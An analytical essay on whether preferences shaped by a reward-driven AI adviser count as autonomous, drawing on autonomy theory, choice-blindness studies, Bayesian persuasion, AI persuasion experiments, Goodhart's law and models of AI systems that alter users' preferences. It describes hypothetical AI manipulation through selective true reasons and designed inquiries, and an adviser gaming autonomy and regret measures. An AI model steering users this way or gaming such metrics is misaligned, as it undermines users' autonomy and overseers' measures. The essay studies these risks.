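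A more capable adviser could plan for Ruth's reaction to the truth. Over the year it might persuade her that everyone who gives advice, including her mother, has some interest in the outcome, and that what matters is whether the advice is true and relevant. Plenty of sensible people believe this. If Ruth came to believe it, she might not resist even after learning about the reward. The second condition would not help, because the adviser encouraged her to reflect and did nothing to inhibit her reflection.

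Christman and his critics found other gaps. In *History and Personal Autonomy*, Mele (1993) pointed out that the third condition requires rationality only when the person reflects on how the desire developed. An influencer could therefore leave the person's judgment intact while the desire formed and impair it afterwards. Christman told Mele privately that he wanted to require rationality in the present too. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) also acknowledged that hypothetical tests are unreliable, because irrelevant accidents could affect what the person would have done. He added that someone may love playing the piano but hate her teacher's methods. If she would have resisted those methods, the 1991 conditions seem to count her love of the piano as not her own, which is hard to believe.

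### Reviewing one's history without alienation

Christman's later test fits the pianist better because it concerns how a person regards the trait once she knows its history, not how she regards the history itself. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman describes someone who thinks her upbringing was too restrictive but accepts the character it gave her. He contrasts her with a devoted revolutionary who discovers that her devotion is entirely due to a kidnapping and torture she had forgotten. If the revolutionary would disown her commitment on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt.

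The fullest version comes from Christman's book *The Politics of Persons* (2009), which *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) quotes and criticises. It applies to a person's basic values and commitments. She must be competent to form effective intentions based on the value in question and have a general capacity to reflect on it critically. We then imagine her reflecting on it at length, in a variety of conditions, with an adequate description of how she came to hold it. Under that reflection she must not be alienated from the value, which would mean feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life. The imagined reflection must also not be constrained by factors that distort reflection.

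Ruth's choice of job may be too specific for this test, but the value she places on adventure is not. Suppose she has lived abroad for two years when a journalist tells her everything about the adviser. She is furious with the company that built it, but she has friends in her new country, likes her work, and would not consider giving up the love of adventure that took her there. Christman describes alienation as a strong reaction in which a person feels constrained by one of her traits and wants to repudiate it. Ruth feels nothing like that about this trait, so she passes for the same reason as the pianist. The influencer also benefits from delay, because the longer Ruth goes without finding out, the more of her life depends on what it led her to value.

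Quante objects that the test is too weak, because it excludes only deep alienation and ignores the many attitudes between that and wholehearted endorsement. Tightening it to exclude every kind of alienation would make it as demanding as the test of full identification that Christman wanted to replace. Quante prefers a "default-and-challenge" structure, in which we presume a person is autonomous until there is a reason to question it. This fits everyday life, in which nobody investigates the history of most preferences. The adviser's reward seems a good ground for a challenge, but nobody may ever raise one if the influence stays hidden, and settling it would still require some standard.

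An influencer may also have shaped Ruth's reflection itself. Christman excludes reflection that results from distorting factors which "guarantee" its outcome. He mentions drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation that stops a person from considering alternatives, and an education that gives students little chance to raise questions. Ruth has experienced none of these, and her adviser did not guarantee an outcome, even if it made one very likely. We could broaden the condition to cover anything that makes one outcome much more likely, but it could then also exclude reflection shaped by a religious upbringing or a good argument.

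The condition must therefore depend mainly on what counts as distortion, and Christman avoids setting that standard too high. He discusses Hardy's Jude, who loves his cousin Sue but is still married to someone else. When Jude reflects on his feelings, he misdescribes them as a friend's concern. Christman takes such cases to show that people often misunderstand themselves without anyone else's influence, so few people would be autonomous if autonomy required undistorted reflection.

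Christman's requirement of varied conditions offers a better repair. We could imagine Ruth reviewing her love of adventure after a month without the adviser, or with a thoughtful friend who has no wish to travel, and before she had committed to the move. An influencer would find it much harder to prepare her for situations it did not choose. This version of the test would expose a new value that lasted only while the adviser kept encouraging it. It would work less well if the adviser had changed many of her values together, because she would bring all of them to every imagined review.

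### Working through a person's capacities

Mele and others put less weight on what a person would say about her history. They require that her attitudes not have come about in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as the capacity to assess her values critically, and to endorse and sustain them. The psychologists who changed Sweet Sally's values while she slept plainly violated this condition, and a natural event with the same effect would violate it too. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who was as gentle as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm changed her values overnight. Many people think Natalie is no more responsible than Sally for the killing that follows. A ban on bypassing explains both judgments, since it doesn't depend on there being a manipulator.

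The ban cannot be absolute. De Marco and Cyr report Mele's case of Carl, who has resolved not to eat snacks for six months. A manipulator's subliminal messages give him a resistible urge to snack about once a day, and he gives in about 5 per cent of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility depends on whether an urge came from a message or arose in the usual way. Ordinary life contains many influences of this sort, so defenders of the ban need to say how much bypassing matters, and for which attitudes.

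Ruth's adviser gives her true and relevant things to think about, and she thinks about them. Because the adviser works entirely through her capacities, it does not violate the ban on bypassing them.

One repair is to combine the ban with Christman's test, since a preference can pass one and fail the other. Ricardo might accept what the site did even though it bypassed his judgment. Ruth's adviser did not bypass her judgment, but she might have resisted had she known about the reward. Requiring both conditions would cast doubt on both preferences. A preference would still pass if it came from true remarks chosen by a method the person would tolerate, and a capable adviser could arrange that.

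Another repair replaces the ban with a positive requirement. Cyr notes that some historical theorists, including Fischer and Ravizza, require a free person to have a certain sort of history, while others require only that she not have a bad one. If the right sort of history involves using one's critical capacities, Ruth's is better than most people's, because she spent a year deliberating about a job and few people do that.

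We could also widen the notion of bypassing a person's capacities to include any influence she has no chance to assess. This would capture what is peculiar about Ruth's case, since she assessed everything the adviser told her but never had a chance to assess how it chose what to tell her. But it would also include a great deal of ordinary influence, such as a newspaper editor deciding what goes on the front page or a friend tactfully avoiding a subject.

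### Small steps

Sally's case is so clear partly because she changes suddenly. Suppose instead that the psychologists had ten years and could only talk to her. Each month they give her a reason to care slightly less about other people. Each change is small enough to be acceptable by the values she holds at the time, and she then judges the next change by the values that result.

A process of influence can pass a procedural test at every step even though the person would have refused its result at the start. Suppose we place a person's attitude on a scale from 0 to 100, and on reflection she will accept a well-argued change of 2 points but nothing larger. If she starts at 10, she would reject a single move to 90, but she would accept each of the forty 2-point steps that lead there. This example is simplified, since real attitudes are not this regular.

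The slow version passes most of the tests more easily than the sudden one. It doesn't bypass Sally's capacities, since she considers each argument. Her approval changes along with her desires, so she stays wholehearted or soon becomes so again. On Christman's 1991 conditions, she passes if we look at each step separately, though she may fail if attending to the process means knowing where it leads. On his 2009 conditions, a sudden change would leave a break in her life story that she might be unable to accept, whereas a slow change leaves the story continuous, and her standards change along with it. Frankfurt's test is the exception, because both versions pass it equally easily.

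Neither the earlier self's agreement nor the later self's approval is a reliable test of whether a change is authentic. Requiring that the earlier Sally would have agreed to the change would exclude both versions of her story. It would also allow the change in another part of Cyr's telling, where the gentle woman had been petty and somewhat cruel at school, disliked this about herself, and worked for years to become gentle. But it would rule out many good changes that people did not want beforehand, as in Pettigrew's example of Holt, who never wanted children and came to value raising one. Letting the later self decide would allow too much, because she judges by the values that the process gave her.

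A narrower fix would count a preference as inauthentic only when someone chose each step in shaping it based on the last, to reach an outcome fixed in advance. That would distinguish what the psychologists do from the way people ordinarily change over their lives, but the test would then depend on the influencer as well as the person being influenced.

### Experiments on choice blindness

These tests treat a person's reflection on a preference as evidence of whether it is hers. Psychologists at Lund University have studied a failure of reflection that they call choice blindness. They secretly replace something a person has chosen or said, then see whether she notices and how she explains the replacement.

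In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Each person saw fifteen pairs. In three of them, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than about 26 per cent even counting suspicions they reported afterwards. Some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

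Preferences between strangers' faces are usually weak, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tested moral opinions instead in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They gave 160 people a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies. A concealed slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements each person had already rated. When participants discussed their answers, 69 per cent failed to notice at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of the views they had just reported.

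In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) tested whether the effect lasts. They altered participants' answers to political questions, then asked some participants only to confirm the altered answers and others to give arguments for them as well. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues a week later, their attitudes had shifted towards the false answers, considerably more so among those who had given arguments. The first experiment had 140 participants, and a second with 232 replicated the result.

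Rieznik and colleagues (2017), working in Argentina, found limits to the effect. In *A Massive Experiment on Choice Blindness in Political Decisions*, they also got people to accept altered answers, but participants were less confident about those answers even when they had not noticed the change. Opinions held with strong agreement and high confidence were much harder to alter. The researchers also did not replicate an earlier Swedish finding that such alterations could affect how people intended to vote. Some participants in these experiments may also have noticed a change and been too polite to mention it, or later repeated a false answer to seem consistent.

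The experiments give good evidence that people can sincerely defend choices they did not make, and some evidence that they may later hold the opinions they defended. That Ruth can explain why she wanted to go is therefore weak evidence that the preference is her own. The 2018 result also suggests a problem with testing ownership by asking people to justify their preferences, because giving the justification may strengthen a preference that someone else supplied.

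Nobody has shown that an influencer can install deep values in this way. The lasting changes were in answers to survey questions, and the researchers tracked them for a week. A commitment to one's family or religion has far more support from memory, habit and other people. The experimenters also deceived participants about their own past answers, which Christman could reasonably count as a factor that distorts reflection. An adviser that kept transcripts could deceive Ruth the same way by misquoting what she said in the spring. She could protect herself by keeping her own copy, but it would help less against an adviser that quoted her accurately, because it would show only that she had changed her mind.

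## Steering through good reasons

The choice-blindness experiments relied on deception, but an influencer can also tell the truth and argue well. The procedural condition most relevant to such an influencer is reasons-responsiveness, which concerns how a person handles the reasons she encounters.

### Fischer and Ravizza's account

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the best-known version in their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They look at the mechanism that actually produced an action, such as deliberation, habit or an irresistible urge. They keep that mechanism fixed, imagine that the person had different reasons, and ask what she would have done.

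The mechanism must be receptive to reasons, which means recognising them in a pattern that other people could understand and that has some basis in reality. Suppose Ruth would count a pay cut of £5,000 as a reason to stay at home, but not a cut of £10,000. She would be responding to a reason, but in a pattern nobody could understand, so she would fail this requirement. The mechanism must also react to reasons, but this requirement is much weaker. It is met if there is some possible situation in which Ruth has sufficient reason to act differently and does so for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza keep it weak because they want to hold people responsible for ignoring good reasons that they recognise.

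Finally, the mechanism must be the person's own, and whether it is depends on her history. She makes it her own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. She learns that her choices affect the world, accepts that others may fairly praise or blame her for them, and has good evidence for both beliefs. A way of reasoning that neuroscientists installed overnight would not be hers.

Fischer and Ravizza are explaining moral responsibility, so using their account to test a preference's authority extends it. Ruth passes the extended test because she decided by ordinary deliberation, which she has treated as her own since her teens, and she would have stayed if her mother had fallen seriously ill. The adviser neither replaced nor damaged her capacity to deliberate.

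### Choosing what the capacity works on

The test covers how Ruth would respond to various reasons, but not which ones she hears. As we saw, the adviser could raise fifteen true points for going and only five against, when there are twenty on each side.

The order of the points can matter too. Suppose Ruth hears them one at a time, gives them equal weight, and makes up her mind once one side is five ahead. If the adviser begins with five points in favour of going, she decides to go before hearing the rest. If she had heard all forty, she would have found the two sides level.

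The adviser can also influence which questions people investigate. It might suggest that Ruth find out what the hospital pays and what flats cost nearby, but never suggest that she find out how many foreign nurses leave within two years. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, expects people to rely increasingly on AI agents to identify the choices and questions they should consider. He worries that the priorities that determine where people end up will then come less and less from the people themselves.

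One defence of the adviser is that somebody has to choose what to mention first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers a similar defence of "nudges", subtle attempts to guide people's choices without coercion. It gives the example of a man on a crowded underground train, who cannot avoid bumping into people but is not thereby entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, any adviser must choose what to mention, but that does not justify choosing it in order to get Ruth abroad.

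### Manipulation by sound argument

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) offers a counterexample to each of several readings of the view that manipulation always bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. Many philosophers hold this view, which implies that an adviser who uses only good reasons, and does not bypass or subvert those capacities, is not a manipulator.

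Gorin argues that a manipulator can engage the victim's reason. In one example, a candidate who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to win religious votes. His plan depends on the voters' ability to infer that he is like them and to see this as a reason to support him. Gorin also argues that a manipulator need not interfere with people's reasoning, for instance by frightening them. A doctor who wants a patient to refuse a treatment tells her truthfully that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, instead of saying that 90 per cent do. The doctor exploits a bias that she already has.

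Perhaps a manipulator prevents reason from doing its job, even if he did not cause the fault. Gorin offers a counterexample to this view if reason's job is to serve a person's own ends. Jacques is convinced that life would not be worth living without God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, shows him the strongest arguments for atheism to get him to kill himself, and Jacques does. Jacques reasons well from his beliefs, though we might think he was wrong about what makes life worth living.

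Gorin therefore adds two cases in which people do what they really have good reason to do. In one, a speaker plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months, so he first gains your trust with sensible advice and sound arguments. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In the other, a politician who cares only about global warming adopts whatever other policies are popular, which we may suppose are also the right ones, and argues for them persuasively.

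These two cases are open to dispute. A critic could say that the speaker was only preparing to manipulate you. The politician's voters may have lacked a fact that mattered to them, since most of them opposed the environmental policy that was her sole motive for standing. Gorin's general explanation of how such cases are possible is harder to dispute. Someone who cares only about whether a reason works will use good reasons whenever they work best. Whether or not we call this manipulation, it shows that an influencer can steer people who are reasoning properly.

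### Persuading someone who reasons perfectly

In "Bayesian Persuasion" (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed that this kind of steering can work even on someone who reasons perfectly and knows what the influencer is doing. In their leading example, a prosecutor chooses the investigation most likely to lead a Bayesian judge to convict. A Bayesian revises her degrees of belief exactly as probability theory requires. The numbers in that example also fit Ruth's case.

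Suppose the probability that the post suits Ruth is 0.3. She will go if she thinks this probability is at least 0.5. Without further information, she stays at home. If she could find out for certain whether it suits her, she would go in 30 per cent of cases.

The adviser earns its reward whenever she goes, so it looks for an inquiry that will send her more often. Say it proposes a two-week trial visit. If the post suits her, the visit always goes well. If the post does not suit her, the visit goes well with probability *q*, which the adviser can adjust by choosing the season and the ward. By Bayes' rule, a good visit changes her probability that the post suits her to

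0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

This is at least 0.5 as long as *q* is no more than 3/7, so the adviser chooses 3/7. The visit then goes well with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and Ruth goes in 60 per cent of cases. In 100 such cases we would expect these results:

| | Visit goes well, Ruth goes | Visit goes badly, Ruth stays |
|---|---|---|
| Post suits her | 30 | 0 |
| Post does not suit her | 30 | 40 |

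No inquiry could raise her probability to 0.5 more than 60 per cent of the time because, before the visit, the average of the probabilities she might hold afterwards must equal 0.3.

The adviser has not hidden anything. Ruth can know the value of *q* and why the adviser chose it, and after a good visit she will still be right to think that the odds are even. But the visit doesn't help her choose well, because she makes the right choice in 70 of the 100 cases, as often as if she had stayed at home.

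The result depends on strong assumptions. The adviser must know Ruth's starting probability and her threshold, and be free to choose *q*. Ruth must have no other information and must go when the odds are exactly even. The adviser must also commit to the inquiry and let her see the result, whatever it is. If it could look first and report only good news, and Ruth knew this, she would treat its silence as bad news. Hiding findings therefore works best on someone who doesn't suspect it. Designing the inquiry can work even when the person knows exactly what the adviser is doing.

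### Other sources of information

A good visit leaves Ruth exactly at her threshold, so even slight evidence against the post would keep her at home. Suppose she also asks a former colleague, who is right 80 per cent of the time both when the post suits her and when it doesn't. With the colleague and no adviser, she would go in 38 per cent of cases. If the adviser knows she will ask the colleague and designs the inquiry most likely to make her go, she goes in about 43 per cent. The adviser therefore raises her chance of going by about 5 percentage points, compared with 60 when it was her only source.

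Ruth could also investigate for herself. At even odds, she has a strong reason to learn more before she resigns, and she could ask for a winter visit or a different ward. The adviser would keep its advantage only if she were too busy to investigate further, or if it also influenced where she looked.

A rival adviser that was rewarded if Ruth stayed would help even more. Suppose each adviser can always add another inquiry. Whenever Ruth is inclined to go but not certain, the rival can propose one that might change her mind, though the chance is small if she is nearly certain. Whenever she is inclined to stay but not certain, the first adviser can do the same. Both advisers run out of such inquiries only when she knows whether the post suits her. This works only if their rewards are opposed, so a second adviser from the same company might not help at all.

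A defender of reasons-responsiveness might treat the adviser's inquiry as part of the mechanism that produced Ruth's decision. We could then ask how well the whole process responds to whether the post suits her. In the original example, she goes abroad in every case where the post suits her and in 3/7 of the cases where it does not. This is far from perfect, but without the inquiry she would have stayed at home in either case. The process therefore passes Fischer and Ravizza's test. It also passes a stricter test, under which an influencer must not make a person less responsive than she would otherwise have been. The defect appears only when we compare the inquiry with a more informative one that she might have had, and a test based on that comparison would need a standard for how good an inquiry she was owed.

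### Experiments on persuasion by AI

Real people are not perfect Bayesians, and no real adviser can set *q* as it likes, so experiments give a better idea of how far influencers can now change people's minds by giving them reasons. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, also in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated a political opinion on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The experiments covered 707 issues and compared these participants with a control group.

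The researchers tried eight persuasive strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Giving the model information about the individual helped much less, adding about 0.4 points on average. This is some evidence against the idea that today's systems persuade mainly by predicting how a particular person will react.

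One part of the study resembles Ruth's adviser. The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect, regardless of whether it was true or balanced. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points among the open-source models, but by much less among the leading commercial ones.

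More persuasive conditions also tended to produce less accurate claims. Overall, 81 per cent of claims were accurate by the researchers' measure. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when it was told to rely on information and 78 per cent under its other instructions. Choosing replies by predicted effect also lowered the accuracy of the open-source models, by about 2 percentage points. But the falsehoods do not seem to explain the persuasion, because one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information. An influencer that made only true claims might therefore lose little persuasive power, as long as it could find enough of them.

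*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, preprint) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Some of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, but it still did better by 4.1 points. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to a debater's message length and writing speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

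The researchers also let participants donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either an AI system or a professional canvasser. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they detected no effect on a new decision about donating. The participants had agreed to take paid surveys, and each conversation lasted only minutes. Nobody yet knows whether a year of daily conversations would sustain or increase such effects.

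It is also unclear whether the participants were responding to reasons in the way Fischer and Ravizza require. The researchers offer three possible explanations for why making more claims works. Each claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. In either case, the AI persuades people through their capacity to assess reasons. The third possibility is that people take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would be a poor way of responding to reasons. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to how much of what they heard was inaccurate. So the experiments show that AI systems can change opinions by supplying information, but not that the people whose minds changed would pass a demanding test of reasons-responsiveness.

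### Is it only persuasion?

A defender of the adviser can say that it only persuaded Ruth, by giving her true and relevant reasons that she found convincing. A recruiter who earns a commission can still teach a nurse something useful about pay, and dialogues full of evidence have reduced some people's belief in conspiracy theories. Refusing to respect a preference because someone had argued for it would penalise people for listening to arguments.

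This reply is right about many people. In the trial visit example, 30 of the 60 who go would still have gone if they had known everything about the post, so the adviser's choice of inquiry made no difference to where they ended up. The other 30 go only because the visit could not reveal that the post was wrong for them. They too acted on real evidence and knew the odds, so nobody fooled them. But they lacked better evidence because the adviser had chosen an inquiry that would not provide it. Good reasons persuaded them, but this does not explain why they met those reasons and not others.

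Everyone decides with incomplete information, as the defender may answer, but ordinary ignorance is less one-sided. If Ruth had come across twenty of the forty considerations by chance, the probability that fifteen or more favoured going would be about 1 in 500. What she hears from friends and newspapers is not a random sample, but their biases do not all favour her taking this post.

A proceduralist could therefore add a condition that the person must have met a fair sample of the relevant reasons, which would still be a test of how the preference arose. The test would need to account for the importance of the reasons as well as the number on each side, because twenty trivial considerations might matter less than one serious one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard from Robert Noggle that might help. By this standard, a person's attention is faulty if she attends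 too much to something less relevant to her choice. But what is relevant to Ruth's choice depends partly on what she values. If the adviser has spent months encouraging her to value adventure, a selection of reasons dominated by adventure may look fair by her own standards.

The new condition could also exclude too much. A sermon or a campaign speech gives one side of a question, and people moved by one can surely form preferences of their own. Listeners usually know that a speech is one-sided and can hear the other side elsewhere. Ruth, by contrast, had come to rely on the adviser to tell her what she needed to consider, and she did not know that it was arguing for one side.

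## What happens when autonomy criteria become targets

Ruth's adviser is rewarded if she goes abroad, whether or not her wish to go passes any test of autonomy. Suppose a regulator requires such advisers to leave people with preferences of their own. The company responds by asking each user whether she stands by her decision and adding her answer to the reward. Training will then push the adviser both to make users want to go abroad and to make their preferences pass the test.

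### Wrong criteria and failed measures

A criterion of autonomy states what makes a preference a person's own, and a proxy is an observable measure used in its place. The company's criterion might be that Ruth would approve of her decision if she thought it over with full information, and its proxy might be her answer to a question on her phone. If the adviser learns to ask the question just after a cheerful message from her new ward, more users will say yes, even though no more of them would approve on informed reflection. The criterion could still be sound, but the company would need a better way to measure it.

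Suppose instead that the company could measure informed approval without error. An adviser that planned for each user's reaction to the truth might still steer people toward whatever its reward favored and get their informed approval. If we think such steering weakens a preference's authority, the criterion itself would be flawed, however accurately it was measured.

We can find out which problem we have by asking whether the trouble would remain if the measure were perfect. Follow-up interviews and better questionnaires are worth paying for only if a perfect measure would remove the trouble. In practice the two problems are easy to confuse, because in both cases the company sees high scores and some users whose preferences look as if the adviser supplied them.

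### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Goodhart's law describes how measures fail under optimisation pressure, the strength of a search for whatever scores highest. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when someone tries to use it to control events. He was writing about monetary policy. The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating Goodhart's remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

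David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens. The simplest, which they call regressional, affects stated endorsement. What Ruth says about her decision depends on what she thinks of it, but also on her mood, her manners and, as the choice-blindness experiments suggest, her readiness to defend whatever she believes she chose. If the company tries fifty versions of the adviser and keeps the one whose users sound most satisfied, it will partly be selecting for polite users. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking basketball players by height alone. It also describes this as the easiest form to deal with, because anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount its scores accordingly. If true endorsement and the error in measuring it are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, a group that scores 10 points above the mean will average only 5 points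 above the mean in true endorsement.

Half of the gain is real in that case, so some pressure is worthwhile. The result is worse if very large errors are common. If a few lonely users give top marks to anything friendly, for example, the highest scores will come almost entirely from error, and pushing for higher ones achieves nothing. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which one occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount.

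Absence of regret is vulnerable to the extremal form, in which a measure works over the ordinary range but not beyond it. People who make their own decisions may well regret them less. But an adviser under heavy pressure to eliminate regret could change the subject whenever Ruth mentioned home, until she never thought about what she had given up. It is unusual to leave one's family and have no regrets at all, and Ruth's lack of regret may have more to do with what she avoids thinking about than with who made the decision. *Embedded Agency* points out that this form is hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system becomes more powerful. Regret might be an excellent measure in every trial the company ran and still fail with a more powerful adviser.

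The company might also reward time spent deliberating. Ruth's year of thought counted in her favour on several of the procedural tests, and people who care about a decision tend to think about it longer and weigh it more carefully. But if caring causes both, making someone take longer will not make her weigh the decision more carefully. The adviser could double the time by giving her information more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has a similar example of this causal form, about answers from a language model. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a program that learns to predict quality may learn to favour length, and selecting the answers it scores highly then yields longer answers that are no better.

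The fourth form, adversarial, occurs when adversaries try to game the proxy, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). Suppose the company counts manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false claims of urgency, and treats a low count as evidence that users decided for themselves. An adviser still rewarded for sending people abroad has reason to find methods that are not on the list, such as choosing which true things to mention. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect to observe this form, because its models were not capable enough for adversarial strategies, and it warned that its results might not hold for models that were.

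### Systems that act on the preferences they serve

In all four forms, the score diverges from what it stands for. But an influencer might also change the person until the score is accurate. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts step by step. At each step, the world is in some state, the system takes an action that affects which states are likely to come next, and a fixed reward function scores the step.

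Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. They write *θ* for a person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. When the system takes action *a*, the world may move from *s* to *s′* and the person from *θ* to *θ′*, with probability

T(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*).

The same event can therefore have several scores, one for each state the person might be in, and somebody has to decide which score the system should maximise.

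In Carroll and colleagues' first example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. As he is now, Bob would score being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. Once he believed them, he would score being shown more at 100. Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the scores Bob would give at each step. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 and showing him the theories every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him. Over two steps, it would leave him alone, because that earns 20 and converting him earns 0. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a class of simple cases where the change is permanent, a system that plans far enough ahead will change a person if doing so gives her a higher average score than she could have had unchanged.

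Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that such a system might have. The one that converts Bob resembles the objective of recommender systems that maximise clicks over time. Scoring everything by a person's final preferences gives a system even more freedom to change those preferences, because her earlier objections are ignored. They think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is similar, since raters judge a reply after reading it.

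Using only a person's first preferences can lock her into them, though it sounds safer. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns what he wants, the system will keep supplying them and pull him back if he loses interest. The system can also change someone for the worse by his own later standards. In a case adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition turns him into a poet who dislikes being one.

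A system that looks only one step ahead avoids some of these problems, but it may still offer clickbait, because people click before they are disappointed. Two other objectives use the preferences a person would have developed without the system. One scores events by those preferences and the other forbids any departure from them, so neither makes room for helping her develop better ones, as we want a good teacher to do. Designers could also choose one set of preferences as the right one, but they would have to justify that choice. The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, permits a policy only if every self the person might become would rate it at least as highly as having the system do nothing.

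The correct objective also can't always be determined from the model alone. Carroll and colleagues describe a tired woman on a sofa whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges now, but she would be glad of them once she felt energetic. Her example has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would approve of the trainer and disapprove of what happens to Bob, and no formula that uses only the numbers can match both judgments.

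### Two ways of coming to want the same thing

Procedural theories of autonomy might supply what the model lacks, since they concern how a preference was formed. But to use one, a designer must turn it into something a system can calculate. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes a version of reflective endorsement. It measures how dissatisfied a person would be, judging by her final preferences, with the whole course of events, including how her preferences changed. Dissatisfaction is high if she would prefer some readily available alternative. The system may act only in ways that keep this dissatisfaction below a set limit.

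Suppose Ruth values staying at 8 and going at 3 at the start of the year. She could come to value staying at 2 and going at 9. The adviser might instill the wish to go through a year of stories about adventurous nurses. Or it might arrange a trial visit, where she discovers that she loves the work. Unlike the visit in the previous example, this one is a fair test of whether the post suits her.

| | Ruth's final values | Outcome | Score by first values | Score by final values |
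|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser does nothing | staying 8, going 3 | stays | 8 | 8 |
| Adviser plants the wish | staying 2, going 9 | goes | 3 | 9 |
| Trial visit | staying 2, going 9 | goes | 3 | 9 |

A system that maximised the score by her final values would rank either way of changing her above leaving her alone. A system that used her first values would leave her alone, as would one that averaged the two scores, since the average is 6 for each change and 8 for doing nothing. No formula that uses only her first preferences, her final preferences and the outcome can distinguish the two changes, because these are the same in the last two rows. Kanwal and Tran's endorsement constraint permits both changes, because staying is worth only 2 by her final values.

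Arguably, the visit changed what Ruth believes about the work, whereas the stories changed what she values. Kanwal and Tran represent beliefs separately from preferences, and another of their constraints says that factual error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences must not be expected to grow. The visit easily satisfies this constraint, but so do the stories if they are true. Requiring error to fall would not help much, because the adviser could add some accurate information about pay. In practice, Carroll and colleagues point out, existing methods for learning what people want do not separate their preferences from their beliefs, moods and biases, so a system might record both changes simply as Ruth's coming to prefer the post.

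We can separate the cases better by asking the first Ruth a more detailed question. Given what she knows now, she values going at 3, but she might value it at 9 if she found that she loved the work. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.3 chance of that and would stay otherwise. The visit is then worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 9 = 8.3 to her, slightly more than the 8 she gets by staying without visiting. She can welcome the visit and still refuse to have the wish planted. This question separates the cases because it takes into account her attitude to how her preferences might change, which the original two numbers left out. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model expresses such attitudes only indirectly, and suggest letting people evaluate changes from one set of preferences to another.

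An influencer could respond by changing those attitudes first. After some months, Ruth might think that nobody's tastes are really their own and that it hardly matters whether hers come from experience or from stories. The designer could guard against this by recording her attitudes before the adviser had any contact with her, but would then have to hold her to them even if she later had good reason to revise them.

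### Capping the influence

Another approach is to limit how far a system may shift anyone's preferences, by whatever means. Kanwal and Tran compare the preferences a person would be expected to have under the system with those expected under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. They limit both the distance between the two at any time and the sum of the distances over the whole period.

If we measure distance by adding the changes in Ruth's two values, planting the wish moves her 6 + 6 = 12 points. The visit also moves her 12 points. A limit of less than 12 points at any one time rules out both, and a higher limit allows both.

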